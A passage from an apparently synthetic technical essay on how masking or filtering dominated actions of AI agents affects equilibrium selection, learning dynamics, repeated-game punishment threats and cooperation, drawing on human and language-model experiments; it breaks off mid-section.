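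Removing X can also help the agents. Suppose the payoffs from playing A and B against an opponent who plays A each fall by 3, to 6 for A and 5 for B. The difference between the payoffs from A and B stays the same against every opposing action, so fictitious play still leads to A with X and to B without it. But each agent now gets 6 when both play A and 7 when both play B, so the mask raises each agent's payoff by 1.

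### Softmax policies and the speed of learning

Removing a strictly dominated action from one agent can change the optimal policies of the agents it deals with, because without the mask, a softmax policy would give even that action some probability. Garrido-Merchán writes that the removal cannot change any agent's optimal policy, but this is generally true only of the masked agent, which should never choose a dominated action.

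Suppose an agent's policy chooses A, B and X with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Against that policy, the other agent earns 5.7 from A and 5.2 from B, so its best response is A. Masking X rescales the policy's probabilities for A and B to about 0.43 and 0.57. The other agent then earns about 3.9 from A and about 7.4 from B, so its best response becomes B. The mask changes the other agent's best response even though it keeps the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B the same.

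In some forms of self-play, this first response determines what all later agents play. Developers sometimes train an agent against a frozen copy of an earlier policy, then freeze the result and train the next agent against that. An untrained softmax policy with equal scores chooses each action with equal probability. In the A, B, X game, the best response to that policy is A, and the best response to A is A, so every later generation plays A. If a mask removes X from the untrained policy, every trained generation plays B.

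Agents that adjust gradually may reach B whether or not X is available. Under exponential weights, a common learning rule, an agent multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηu) every round and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The term u is the action's expected payoff against the other agent's current probabilities, and η is the step size. Suppose both agents start from uniform policies with X available. If η is 2, one round raises the probability of A to about 0.94, above the 7/8 needed to sustain A, and the agents converge on A. If η is 0.5, one round takes them to about 0.65 on A, 0.33 on B and 0.02 on X. With X almost gone, A earns about 6.0 and B about 7.5, so the agents converge on B.

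In this game, masking X changes where agents end up only if their step size is above about 1.5, because agents with smaller steps stop playing X before they have committed to A.

Other agents never stop exploring. Garrido-Merchán describes a quantal response equilibrium as the fixed point that self-play can reach when every agent uses a softmax policy at a constant temperature. Each agent's policy has to be the softmax of the payoffs that the other agents' policies produce:

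$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{\exp\bigl(u_i(a,\pi_{-i})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\bigl(u_i(a',\pi_{-i})/\tau\bigr)}.$$

Here τ is the temperature, and a higher τ makes the policy more random. Solving this equation for the A, B, X game, with both agents using the same policy, gives the following probabilities.

| Temperature | Actions available | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B, X | 37.3% | 36.4% | 26.3% |
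| 20 | A, B | 45.8% | 54.2% | – |
| 10 | A, B, X | 39.0% | 40.7% | 20.3% |
| 10 | A, B | 40.8% | 59.2% | – |

At a temperature of 20, agents choose X often enough to make A slightly more likely than B, and masking X makes B more likely than A. Below a temperature of about 13, B is already more likely than A in this solution, and the mask increases its lead. At very low temperatures, agents practically never choose X, so the softmax equilibria with and without it are almost the same. The mask therefore changes this kind of equilibrium most when agents still explore a lot, usually early in training.

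### Experiments with people

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990) tested whether dominated actions affect which equilibrium people reach. Participants played games in which one equilibrium was better for both players than another. Play nearly always ended in an equilibrium, but not always the better one. Which equilibrium they reached could depend on what a player would earn if the rival chose a dominated action, so Cooper and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that dominated actions are irrelevant.

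According to Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?*, Cooper and colleagues built six of their games by adding a third, cooperative action, which was dominated, to the same stag hunt. A stag hunt is a two-action game in which one equilibrium pays both players more but is riskier to aim for. A typical one pays 1,000 each if both players take the risk and nothing to a player who takes it alone, while the safe action always pays 800. In four of the six games, mutual cooperation would have paid both players more than either equilibrium. The subjects played a series of one-shot games against changing partners, so they had little chance to build a reputation, and they mostly didn't choose the cooperative action.

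The stag hunt was the same in all six games, so a theory that ignores dominated actions would predict the same equilibrium in each. *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), an earlier version of the study, suggests that players may at first think their opponent might cooperate, even though cooperation is dominated, and choose their own action partly for that case. The A, B, X game works the same way. Under uniform beliefs, A is the better choice only if it pays more than 6 against X, so lowering that payoff from 10 to 5 would move the agents to B without changing A and B's payoffs against each other.

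*On the Relevance of Irrelevant Strategies* (Arad, Bachi and Maltz, 2023) compares games with and without an extra action, which is closer to the effect of a mask than changing a payoff is. Its 238 subjects, undergraduates in Tel Aviv, played variants of eight two-player games. Four were coordination games in which the players preferred different equilibria, as in Bach or Stravinsky, and four had a single equilibrium. In some variants, the row player had a third action that was either dominated by one of the original two or an exact duplicate of one. No subject played the same role in both a game and its extended version, and none learned any results until the end.

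In the coordination games, adding a dominated action made row players more likely to choose the action that dominated it. Column players, whose own options had not changed, became more likely to choose the best response to that action. Pairs also reached the corresponding equilibrium more often. Arad and colleagues found no evidence of these effects in the games with a single equilibrium. They suggest that the extra action made one equilibrium stand out, which helped players coordinate.

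In individual choice, psychologists call this the decoy effect. If a shopper is torn between products A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A tends to increase sales of A. Arad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Amaldoss and colleagues in which a decoy changed the row players' choices even in one-shot games, but the column players adapted only when the game was repeated with feedback. So even when a filter changes an agent's behavior at once, the agents it interacts with may take time to respond.

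A softmax policy with fixed scores has no decoy effect, because masking one action leaves the probability ratios between the others unchanged. Duplicate actions do affect it, and an output filter creates a duplicate when it replaces a blocked action with an existing one.

An outcome can help people coordinate even if it is not an equilibrium. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008), in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, gave pairs of subjects a large grid with thirty equilibria that each paid 100 to both players. They then lowered one of the thirty payoffs to 46, 87 or 99, so that it stood out but was no longer an equilibrium. Some players chose the odd payoff, and others used it as a reference point to coordinate on a closely related equilibrium. The effect depended on the size of the odd payoff and became much stronger as players had time to adjust. A mask that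 removes such a reference point could make coordination harder, even though it removes no equilibrium action.

The order in which people play the two versions of a game can also matter. In *An experiment on coordination in a modified stag hunt game*, Guarnieri, Luzzati and Marchetti added a dominated action to a stag hunt. Subjects who played the ordinary game first became less willing to take the risky action after the extra one was added. Those who started with the extra action tended to move towards the better equilibrium when it was removed. Removal has the opposite effect on fictitious play in the A, B, X game, where removing X early moves the agents to the lower-payoff equilibrium.

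These experiments are good evidence against the assumption that people ignore dominated actions when a game has several equilibria. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, which may not share people's sense of what stands out. The argument from initial beliefs seems more likely to apply to AI agents, because it assumes only that an agent gives the dominated action some probability and responds to what it expects.

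### Selection in large populations

Another line of research studies which equilibrium a population spends most of its time in when its members usually choose best responses but sometimes make mistakes. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely rare. When there are two candidates, the stochastically stable one is usually the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

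Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, defines one action as risk-dominant over another if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. In the A, B, X game, B is risk-dominant over A because it earns 7.5 against such an opponent, while A earns 4.5. In a game with only these two actions, a population that learns by imitation moves towards the risk-dominant one from a larger range of starting points.

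Suppose a large population plays the A, B, X game and every mistake is equally likely. If everyone chooses A, at least 1/8 of the population must choose B by mistake before B becomes the best response. If everyone chooses B and X is masked, more than 7/8 must choose A by mistake before A becomes the best response. If X is available, A becomes the best response once 7/17 of the population, about 41 per cent, choose X by mistake. Leaving B therefore takes far fewer mistakes when X is available, but leaving A takes fewer still, so B remains the long-run outcome.

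Raising A's payoff against X from 10 to 50 changes the result. Slightly more than 7/57 of the population, or 12.3 per cent, would then have to choose X by mistake before the rest left B. That is just below the 12.5 per cent needed to leave A, so the population would spend almost all its time at A. Masking X would make B the long-run outcome again.

A population can even settle on an equilibrium that is both riskier and worse for everyone. If we keep the payoff of 50 and again subtract 3 from the payoffs of A and B against A, the comparisons between A and B don't change. The population therefore still settles on A, but everyone now gets 6 instead of the 7 available at B. *Equilibrium selection in coordination games* also gives an example in which strictly dominated actions lead to an equilibrium that is inferior in both respects. Masking the dominated action in such a case would benefit the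 whole population.

The argument depends on how agents make mistakes. If X's payoff were −1,000, agents who make uniformly random mistakes would choose it as often as before, but softmax agents would practically never choose it. Yet Miękisz's *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* shows that a dominated action can matter even when agents make worse mistakes less often. In its model, players sit on a grid and play the same action against each of four neighbours. They have two equilibrium actions, High and Low, and High is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. Nearly everyone plays High in the long run if there is no dominated action, but adding one makes nearly everyone in a large enough population play Low over a range of moderate noise levels.

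This happens because a player surrounded by others playing Low loses little by mistakenly switching to either of the other two actions, while a player surrounded by others playing High loses little by switching to only one. So there are many more ways for a population to be almost entirely Low than almost entirely High. In a large population, this can outweigh a small difference in payoffs.

The difference has to be very small. At noise level T, the proof uses a payoff advantage for High of less than half of e^(−4/T), or about 0.0002 when T is 0.5. High also returns if the noise falls far enough. Miękisz describes a different mechanism in a model by Myatt and Wallace, where the noise comes from new players with slightly different preferences. There the population can easily move from the equilibrium that would otherwise prevail to the dominated action, and from that action it moves to another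 equilibrium.

### Learning without regret

In the cases so far, the agents eventually stopped choosing the dominated action or chose it only by mistake. But some outcomes of learning consist only of dominated actions.

An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round and what it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm brings the average regret per round to zero or below in the long run. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* that if all agents use such algorithms, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Conversely, for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some combination of no-regret algorithms converges to it.

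In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. Each move also has a copy that works the same way but always earns 0.1 less, so the original strictly dominates it. Suppose both players use only copies, and the six combinations that don't tie are equally likely. Each player wins half the time and earns an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per round. A player who committed to the original rock would face rock, paper and scissors equally often, win a third of the time, and average 0.33. The same holds for the original paper and scissors, so neither player has any regret.

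This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players use only strictly dominated actions. It remains an equilibrium as long as playing a copy instead of the original lowers the payoff by no more than 1/6. Masking the copies would remove the pattern. If the players then coordinated the same way using the original moves, each would earn 0.5 instead of 0.4. But they might instead play the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses evenly among the three original moves and ties reduce the average payoff to 0.33.

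Standard algorithms won't necessarily produce this pattern. Under exponential weights with step size η, a copy's payoff is 0.1 lower than its original's in every round, so after t rounds its probability relative to the original has been multiplied by e^(−0.1ηt). If η is 0.01, that ratio halves about every 700 rounds. The copies eventually disappear, but they could affect other agents for a long time, and for even longer if the payoff gap were smaller.

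Swap regret is a stricter test of learning. It measures what an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, the agent would gain 0.1 each time it replaced the copied rock with the original. If all agents drive their swap regret to zero, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Masking a strictly dominated action does not change that set, but it may still affect which of these equilibria the agents reach.

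### Options that nobody uses

An action can also affect a game when a player passes it up, because other players can infer from that choice what the player intends. This reasoning is called forward induction. Suppose the row player in Bach or Stravinsky can take a guaranteed payoff of 1.5 instead of playing. If it plays anyway, it presumably hopes to meet at Bach and earn 2, since meeting at Stravinsky would earn it only 1. The column player can work this out and go to Bach.

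The option can be as wasteful as burning money. Suppose the row player can publicly destroy 0.5 of its own payoff before the two players choose a concert. Burning the money and then going to Stravinsky would earn it at most 0.5. Without burning, it can earn 2/3 on average, whatever the column player does, by going to Bach with probability 1/3 and to Stravinsky with probability 2/3. A column player who sees the money burn should therefore expect the row player to go to Bach, and go there too. Burning would then give the row player 1.5.

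The same reasoning applies if the row player doesn't burn the money. It would earn at most 1 by going to Stravinsky, less than the 1.5 it could have had by burning. So the column player should again expect it at Bach, and the row player earns the full 2. It gets its preferred equilibrium because it could have burned money, although it never does. A filter that blocked wasteful spending would remove this advantage, and the row player might end up at Stravinsky.

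Burning money is not strictly dominated in this game, because it is the row player's best choice if the column player would go to Bach only after seeing the money burn. The guarantee for strictly dominated actions therefore doesn't cover this mask, even if nobody has ever burned money.

The inference is also demanding for players. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested the version in which one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. The option changed how people played, but the evidence for forward induction was limited. Part of the effect arose because giving only one player the option made one equilibrium stand out. A mask could remove that asymmetry whether or not the agents reason by forward induction.

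### When the blocked action makes no difference

A strictly dominated action has no effect on another agent's best response if all of that agent's own actions earn the same against it. To compare A with B, an agent adds up the differences in their payoffs, weighted by what it believes the other agent will do:

$$\sum_{c\neq X}p(c)\,\bigl[u(A,c)-u(B,c)\bigr]\;+\;p(X)\,\bigl[u(A,X)-u(B,X)\bigr].$$

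If A and B have the same payoff against X, the last term is zero. Masking X then multiplies the remaining probabilities by the same factor, which can't change the sign of the sum. In the A, B, X game, if A's payoff against X is set to 0 to match B's, fictitious play from uniform beliefs leads to B with or without the mask. A designer who knows the other agents' payoffs can check this condition before adding a mask.

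The effect on best responses also disappears if the other agents are sure that nobody will choose the dominated action. An agent that works out that X is never worth choosing expects nobody to choose it, so masking X doesn't change its beliefs. Proposals for safe Pareto improvements, which restrict agents in ways meant to leave all of them better off, rely on an assumption of this kind. The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly in the A, B, X game. If an agent thinks A and B are equally likely, B is still its best response as long as it gives X a probability below 3/13.

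If a game has only one equilibrium, agents have no others to select, which is consistent with Arad and colleagues finding no effect in their single-equilibrium games. But learning agents may not reach that equilibrium. Rock-Paper-Scissors with costly copies has a single Nash equilibrium, and no-regret play can still stay away from it. A safer case is a game that repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions reduces to one outcome, such as the game of the two vendors. That outcome is the only correlated equilibrium, so agents without swap regret approach it whether or not a mask has already removed some of the dominated actions.

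Communication may also help, because agents that can agree on an equilibrium have less need to guess from the list of available actions. Devetag and Ortmann report that in later stag hunt experiments, including games with the extra dominated action, coordination failure was common without communication, remained significant when only one player could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

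## Can blocking a punishment that is never used end cooperation?

The guarantee for strictly dominated actions holds only for the game the agents are playing, and when agents meet repeatedly, that game is longer than the single round in the payoff table. An action that is always a poor choice in one round can still be useful as a threat. If the threat works, no agent carries it out, so a designer who looks only at what the agents do won't see that the action matters.

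### How future rounds support cooperation

In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game, called the stage game, over and over and see each other's past choices. Each player's strategy specifies an action for every possible history of those choices. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A low δ can represent impatience or a high chance that the game will end before the next round.

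Garrido-Merchán works through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, both players defect. In the repeated game, both can use grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

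$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta\ge\tfrac12.$$

Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it answers one defection with one defection. A player facing it can defect every other round and alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, which beats steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3.

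Threats also require memory, so blocking a punishment takes no threat away from agents without it. Such agents can only play an equilibrium of the stage game each round, which here means defecting. According to Garrido-Merchán, one bit of memory is enough to support cooperation.

### A dominated action that works as a threat

We now add a third action, H, which harms both the other player and the player who uses it. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of its own action (row) and the other player's action (column).

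| | Other: C | Other: D | Other: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **D** | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| **H** | −1 | −1 | −2 |

D strictly dominates both C and H, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose D, whether or not H is masked.

A plan that includes H need not be dominated in the repeated game. Consider an opponent that plays D until someone harms it and plays C from then on. If δ is 0.45, an agent that always plays D gets 1 every round, for a discounted total of about 1.82. An agent that plays H once and D afterwards gets −1 in the first round and 5 in every later round, for a discounted total of about 3.09.

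Masking H leaves the Prisoner's Dilemma above, in which players can sustain cooperation in every round only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. No other punishment in that game can lower this threshold, because a player who always chooses D gets at least 1 per round whatever the other player does.

With H available, the players can agree on a short, harsh punishment. Both play C. If either deviates, both play H for one round and then return to C. If either deviates during the punishment, they repeat it. A player who defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 now and loses 3 − (−2) = 5 in the next round, so cooperation holds when 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4.

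The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A player who switches from H to D during the punishment round gains 1 (−1 instead of −2), but this triggers another round of H, which lowers its payoff in the next round by 5. Punishing is therefore worthwhile when δ is at least 0.2. The threat is credible whenever it is strong enough to work, and the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

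At a discount factor of 0.45, the mask decides the outcome:

| What a player does | What follows | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | Cooperation continues | 5.45 |
| Defects, H available | One round of mutual H, then cooperation | 5.20 |
| Defects, H masked | Mutual D forever | 5.82 |

Permanent cooperation is an equilibrium with H but not without it, even though neither player would ever have chosen H. An output filter that replaces H with D has the same effect, because D was already available. Masking H for only one agent also removes the equilibrium, because the other agent then faces no punishment worse than D.

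Other punishments can widen the range of discount factors at which the mask ends cooperation. If players punish a defection with one round of mutual H and then D forever, they can sustain cooperation at discount factors as low as 1/3, where cooperating and defecting are both worth 4.5. No punishment can sustain cooperation below 1/3, because a player who always chooses D gets at least −1 per round. The mask therefore rules out permanent cooperation for every discount factor from 1/3 up to, but not including, 1/2.

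Longer punishments are not always more effective. To sustain cooperation by punishing defection with two rounds of mutual H before returning to C, the players need a discount factor of about 0.447, compared with 0.4 for one round. Two rounds would deter defection at lower discount factors, but players would then refuse to carry out the first round.

A filter that sometimes fails weakens the threat without removing it. Suppose 17 per cent of attempts at H succeed and the filter changes the rest to D. A player who always chooses D then expects at least 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 per round, so permanent cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.46. If the discount factor is 0.45, this filter rules out permanent cooperation, just as a perfect filter would.

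### What survives the mask

The agents may still cooperate in some other way. Suppose H is masked and the players alternate each round, with one playing D and the other C. If either deviates, both play D forever. The player whose turn it is to play C gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on. Defecting would get it 1 in every round. Taking turns is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 1/4, so it is still an equilibrium at 0.45.

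It is worse than permanent cooperation, though. The pair earns a total of 5 per round instead of 6. With discounting, which gives earlier rounds more weight, the player who starts with D averages 3.45 per round and the other averages 1.55. The agents also have to settle who plays D first.

Much more patient agents can keep cooperating in every round with or without H, and for them the mask mainly removes bad equilibria. In a two-player game like this one, players who are patient enough and share a source of randomness can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax value, the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this form of the folk theorem in 1986.

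H lowers each player's minmax value from 1 to −1. Very patient players could then settle into an equilibrium that pays each an average of 0, because anyone who deviated would face H. Masking H removes that equilibrium, and any that remains pays each player at least 1 per round on average. The same mask can therefore end cooperation between moderately patient agents and protect very patient ones from a harmful equilibrium.

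### When everyone knows which round is last

The argument so far assumes that there is no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and a threat to play H then is no more credible than the threat of a price war in the entry game. Both therefore play D in the last round whatever happened before, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the C, D, H game is repeated a known, finite number of times, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to play D in every round, and masking H doesn't change it.

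This changes if the stage game has a second, worse equilibrium. If D's payoff against H falls from −1 to −3, H becomes the best response to H and is no longer dominated. Mutual H is then an equilibrium that gives each player −2, alongside mutual D, which gives each player 1.

Suppose the agents play twice, with no discounting. They play C in the first round, then D if both cooperated and H if either did not. Cooperating in the first round gets each player 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting gets 5 − 2 = 3. The threat to play H is credible because mutual H is an equilibrium of the last round. If a mask removes H, mutual D is the only equilibrium of the last round, so the players cannot reward or punish first-round play. Both play D twice and get 2 each instead of 4.

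Benoit and Krishna proved a general version in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985). Suppose every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game and, with more than two players, a technical condition also holds. If the game is repeated enough times, it then has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax values. A designer who masks an action to get rid of a bad equilibrium may therefore remove the threat that supported a better outcome.

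Players also need enough time to retaliate. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over territory. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules so that players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. For a simplified version with at least six players, they prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to disband their units in the same year, because the others would seize the centres of anyone who broke the arrangement. Disbanding earlier gives everyone more points. Disbanding together two years before the end is not an equilibrium, because an attacker can take undefended centres and the others have too little time to respond.

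Blocking every attack in such a game would remove both the temptation to attack and the threat of retaliation. Blocking attacks by only some players would keep those players from joining in retaliation while leaving the others tempted to attack. When Mukobi and colleagues tested language models from 2023 on the full game, most scored high by disarming together but were highly exploitable, which suggests that they had disarmed without a reliable threat of retaliation.

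### Punishment in experiments with people

Economists study punishment mainly in public goods games. In the usual version, four people each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every member, so the group gets 1.6 tokens but the contributor loses 0.6. In a single round, contributing nothing strictly dominates every other choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses human benchmarks of contributing 50 per cent of the endowment in the first round and 15 per cent in the tenth.

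In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let participants pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions. Punishing only loses the punisher money in the current round, so if players are selfish and know when the game ends, theory predicts that nobody will punish. People punished anyway, even when they met new partners every round, and contributions rose. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) puts the rise in final-round contributions across this line of experiments at about 12 tokens out of 20, with a range of 3.0 to 15.2.

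These results show that removing a dominated option can reduce cooperation, but they don't isolate the effect of an unused threat, since participants did punish each other. They also don't show whether allowing punishment makes the group better off. In a common version of the game, a player pays 1 token to take 3 from another, which destroys 4 in total. Each extra token contributed to the pot gives the group a net gain of 0.6, so each token spent on punishment has to raise total contributions by almost 7 tokens to offset the loss. If contributions rise by 12 tokens per person, the group gains as long as members spend less than 1.8 tokens each per round on punishment.

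In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) added a costly punishment option, similar to H in the example above, to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The option increased cooperation but not average payoffs, and the people who earned the most tended not to use it. Masking punishment in that experiment would have reduced cooperation without lowering average payoffs.

Some people also punish those who contribute the most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that this antisocial punishment varied between societies. Teo describes it as retaliation against cooperators by free riders who have been punished. Such punishment cancels the incentive to contribute while still destroying tokens, so removing the option to punish can raise everyone's payoff.

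### Learning agents that can time each other out

An early experiment with learning agents shows that how often an action is currently used can be a misleading guide to its importance. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve agents to collect apples that regrow faster when more apples are nearby and never regrow where agents have picked them all. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing brought no direct reward and took time away from collecting apples.

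At first the agents found no benefit in the beam and quickly learned not to use it. By about episode 900, they had become so good at harvesting that they began to exhaust the apples. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random. After about episode 1,500, they learned to use the beam to stop others from taking scarce apples, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of an episode.

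A designer who checked the agents during the first phase would have seen that using the beam took time and brought no benefit, and might have masked it. The agents used the beam more and more as training went on, and it saved the apples by keeping some harvesters out of the game rather than by deterring them. The experiment is therefore evidence that removing a hostile action can harm a group, but not that the threat of one sustains cooperation when it is never used.

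The trained agents also used the beam too much. Perolat and colleagues estimated the payoffs and found that late in training, each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it, so restricting some of them could have helped the group.

### Language-model agents with and without sanctions

The option to punish has often failed to increase cooperation among agents built on language models. Bin Tareaf ran the four-player public goods game with open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Adding punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

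Median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per agent per round, which destroys 10 points per agent. If an entire group went from contributing nothing to contributing everything, each member would gain only 12 points. This much punishment would therefore use up most of the gain even if it worked perfectly.

Teo found a similar pattern in six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. Average contributions in the final round were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower when punishment was available. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors more, but contributions still didn't rise. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next, so retaliation doesn't explain the pattern.

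A threat deters an agent only if it depends on what that agent does. Agents that punish at random, or punish contributors, give nobody a reason to contribute. Masking punishment for them prevents the payoff losses it would cause.

Two of Bin Tareaf's models never bought any punishment, and adding the option didn't change their contributions. This is weak evidence that unused threats don't matter, because without punishment one of these models already contributed exactly half its endowment in the first and last rounds and the other contributed everything, so there was no decline for a threat to prevent. The comparisons also may not measure incentives alone, since adding a punishment stage changes the prompt too, and small changes in presentation can have large effects. In a separate game, swapping the order of two actions in the prompt cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

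In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group with rewards and punishments and a group with neither. Agents using Llama-3.3-70B chose the first group more than 99 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 in the human study the experiment was based on. The agents punished about six times for every hundred rewards, whereas the human participants punished more often than they rewarded.

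A working threat of punishment would produce high contributions with hardly any punishment, but rewards or a general tendency to cooperate could also explain them. Agents using o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average. One of these agents, explaining why it contributed nothing, noted that its group had no way to enforce cooperation. The agents chose their own groups, so differences between the groups may reflect which agents joined them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

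Other studies suggest that enforcement can affect whether language-model agents cooperate. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the experimenters let the model set the size of the penalties. With higher fixed penalties, the agents switched to cooperative strategies. This fits the C, D, H example, where cooperation at a given discount factor depends on how severe the punishment is.

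In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation with a single shared reward, then tested versions from different stages of training in collective-action games. This training did not reliably make the agents more cooperative, and their cooperation varied with the incentives and enforcement in each situation.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case closer to an unused threat. Language-model agents in a public goods game punished only at the start, but their contributions afterwards stayed higher than those of a group without punishment. The continuing threat could explain this, but so could a habit of contributing that the agents formed early on. Masking punishment after contributions had settled, and telling the agents, would help separate the two explanations, because contributions should fall if the threat was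 sustaining them.

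## Does an agent gain or lose when only its own actions are restricted?

Restricting an agent's actions can never help it in an environment that doesn't react. Other agents do react, so losing an option can hurt the restricted agent by more than the option was worth, or even help it. In two-player zero-sum games, however, a restriction never helps the restricted agent.

### Two-player zero-sum games

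In a two-player zero-sum game, write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. If the row player can choose from a set of strategies X and the column player from Y, the most the row player can guarantee itself is

$$v(X)=\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{y\in Y}\ u(x,y).$$

Suppose a mask shrinks the row player's strategy set X to X′. Every strategy in X′ was already in X and guarantees the same payoff as before, because the column player still has all its options. The best guarantee in X′, v(X′), therefore can't exceed the best guarantee in X, v(X). John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that every equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives the row player exactly its best guarantee, so the mask can't raise the row player's equilibrium payoff or lower the column player's.

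In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, each player averages 0 per round in equilibrium. If a mask removes Rock for one player, the opponent no longer has a reason to play Paper. In the new equilibrium, the masked player chooses Paper a third of the time and Scissors otherwise, while the opponent chooses Rock a third of the time and Scissors otherwise. The masked player loses an average of 1/3 per round.

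A mask doesn't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the player has an optimal strategy that doesn't use the blocked action. The proof only compares equilibria, so a mask can still help an agent that plays badly, as it helped Gibson's random poker player. The result also holds only for games with exactly two players. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. A mask can have the same effects in this three-player game as in the original.

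### How a mask can hurt the masked agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two unrestricted agents both defect and get 1 each. If a mask removes defection for the first agent only, the second still defects, so the first agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the second's rises from 1 to 5.

The masked agent loses 1 and its partner gains 4. Total payoffs rise from 2 to 5, so a developer who measured only the total would record an improvement. Repeating the game doesn't help the masked agent if it can only cooperate, because its partner can defect in every round without consequences. If the mask applied to both agents, each would get 3.

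### How a mask can help the masked agent

In the next game, a mask has the opposite effect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The row player earns 1 more from Bottom than from Top whatever the column player does. The column player expects Bottom and chooses Right, so both get 4. If a mask removes Bottom, the column player's best response becomes Left, and the row player gets 5 while the column player gets 2. Losing its dominant action therefore raises the row player's payoff by 1. A promise to play Top wouldn't have had the same effect, because the row player would have switched to Bottom and earned 6 once the column player chose Left.

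The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who has visibly lost the power to make concessions can get a better deal, because the other side must accept the negotiator's terms or get no deal. Heinrich von Stackelberg described a related advantage in 1934 for a firm that sets its output before its rival does. Game theorists now call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, and the player who responds a follower.

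If the follower has a single best response to each action, a leader who can choose its own commitment does at least as well as in any equilibrium without randomisation, because it can commit to the action it would have played in that equilibrium. A safety filter does not guarantee this, because its designer chooses which action to block for safety reasons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by committing to defect than by committing to cooperate, so a mask that blocks defection imposes the worse commitment. The benefit of a commitment also depends on whether the other agents can observe it reliably.

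Competition between firms shows that the direction of a restriction matters. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) describe two firms that each choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

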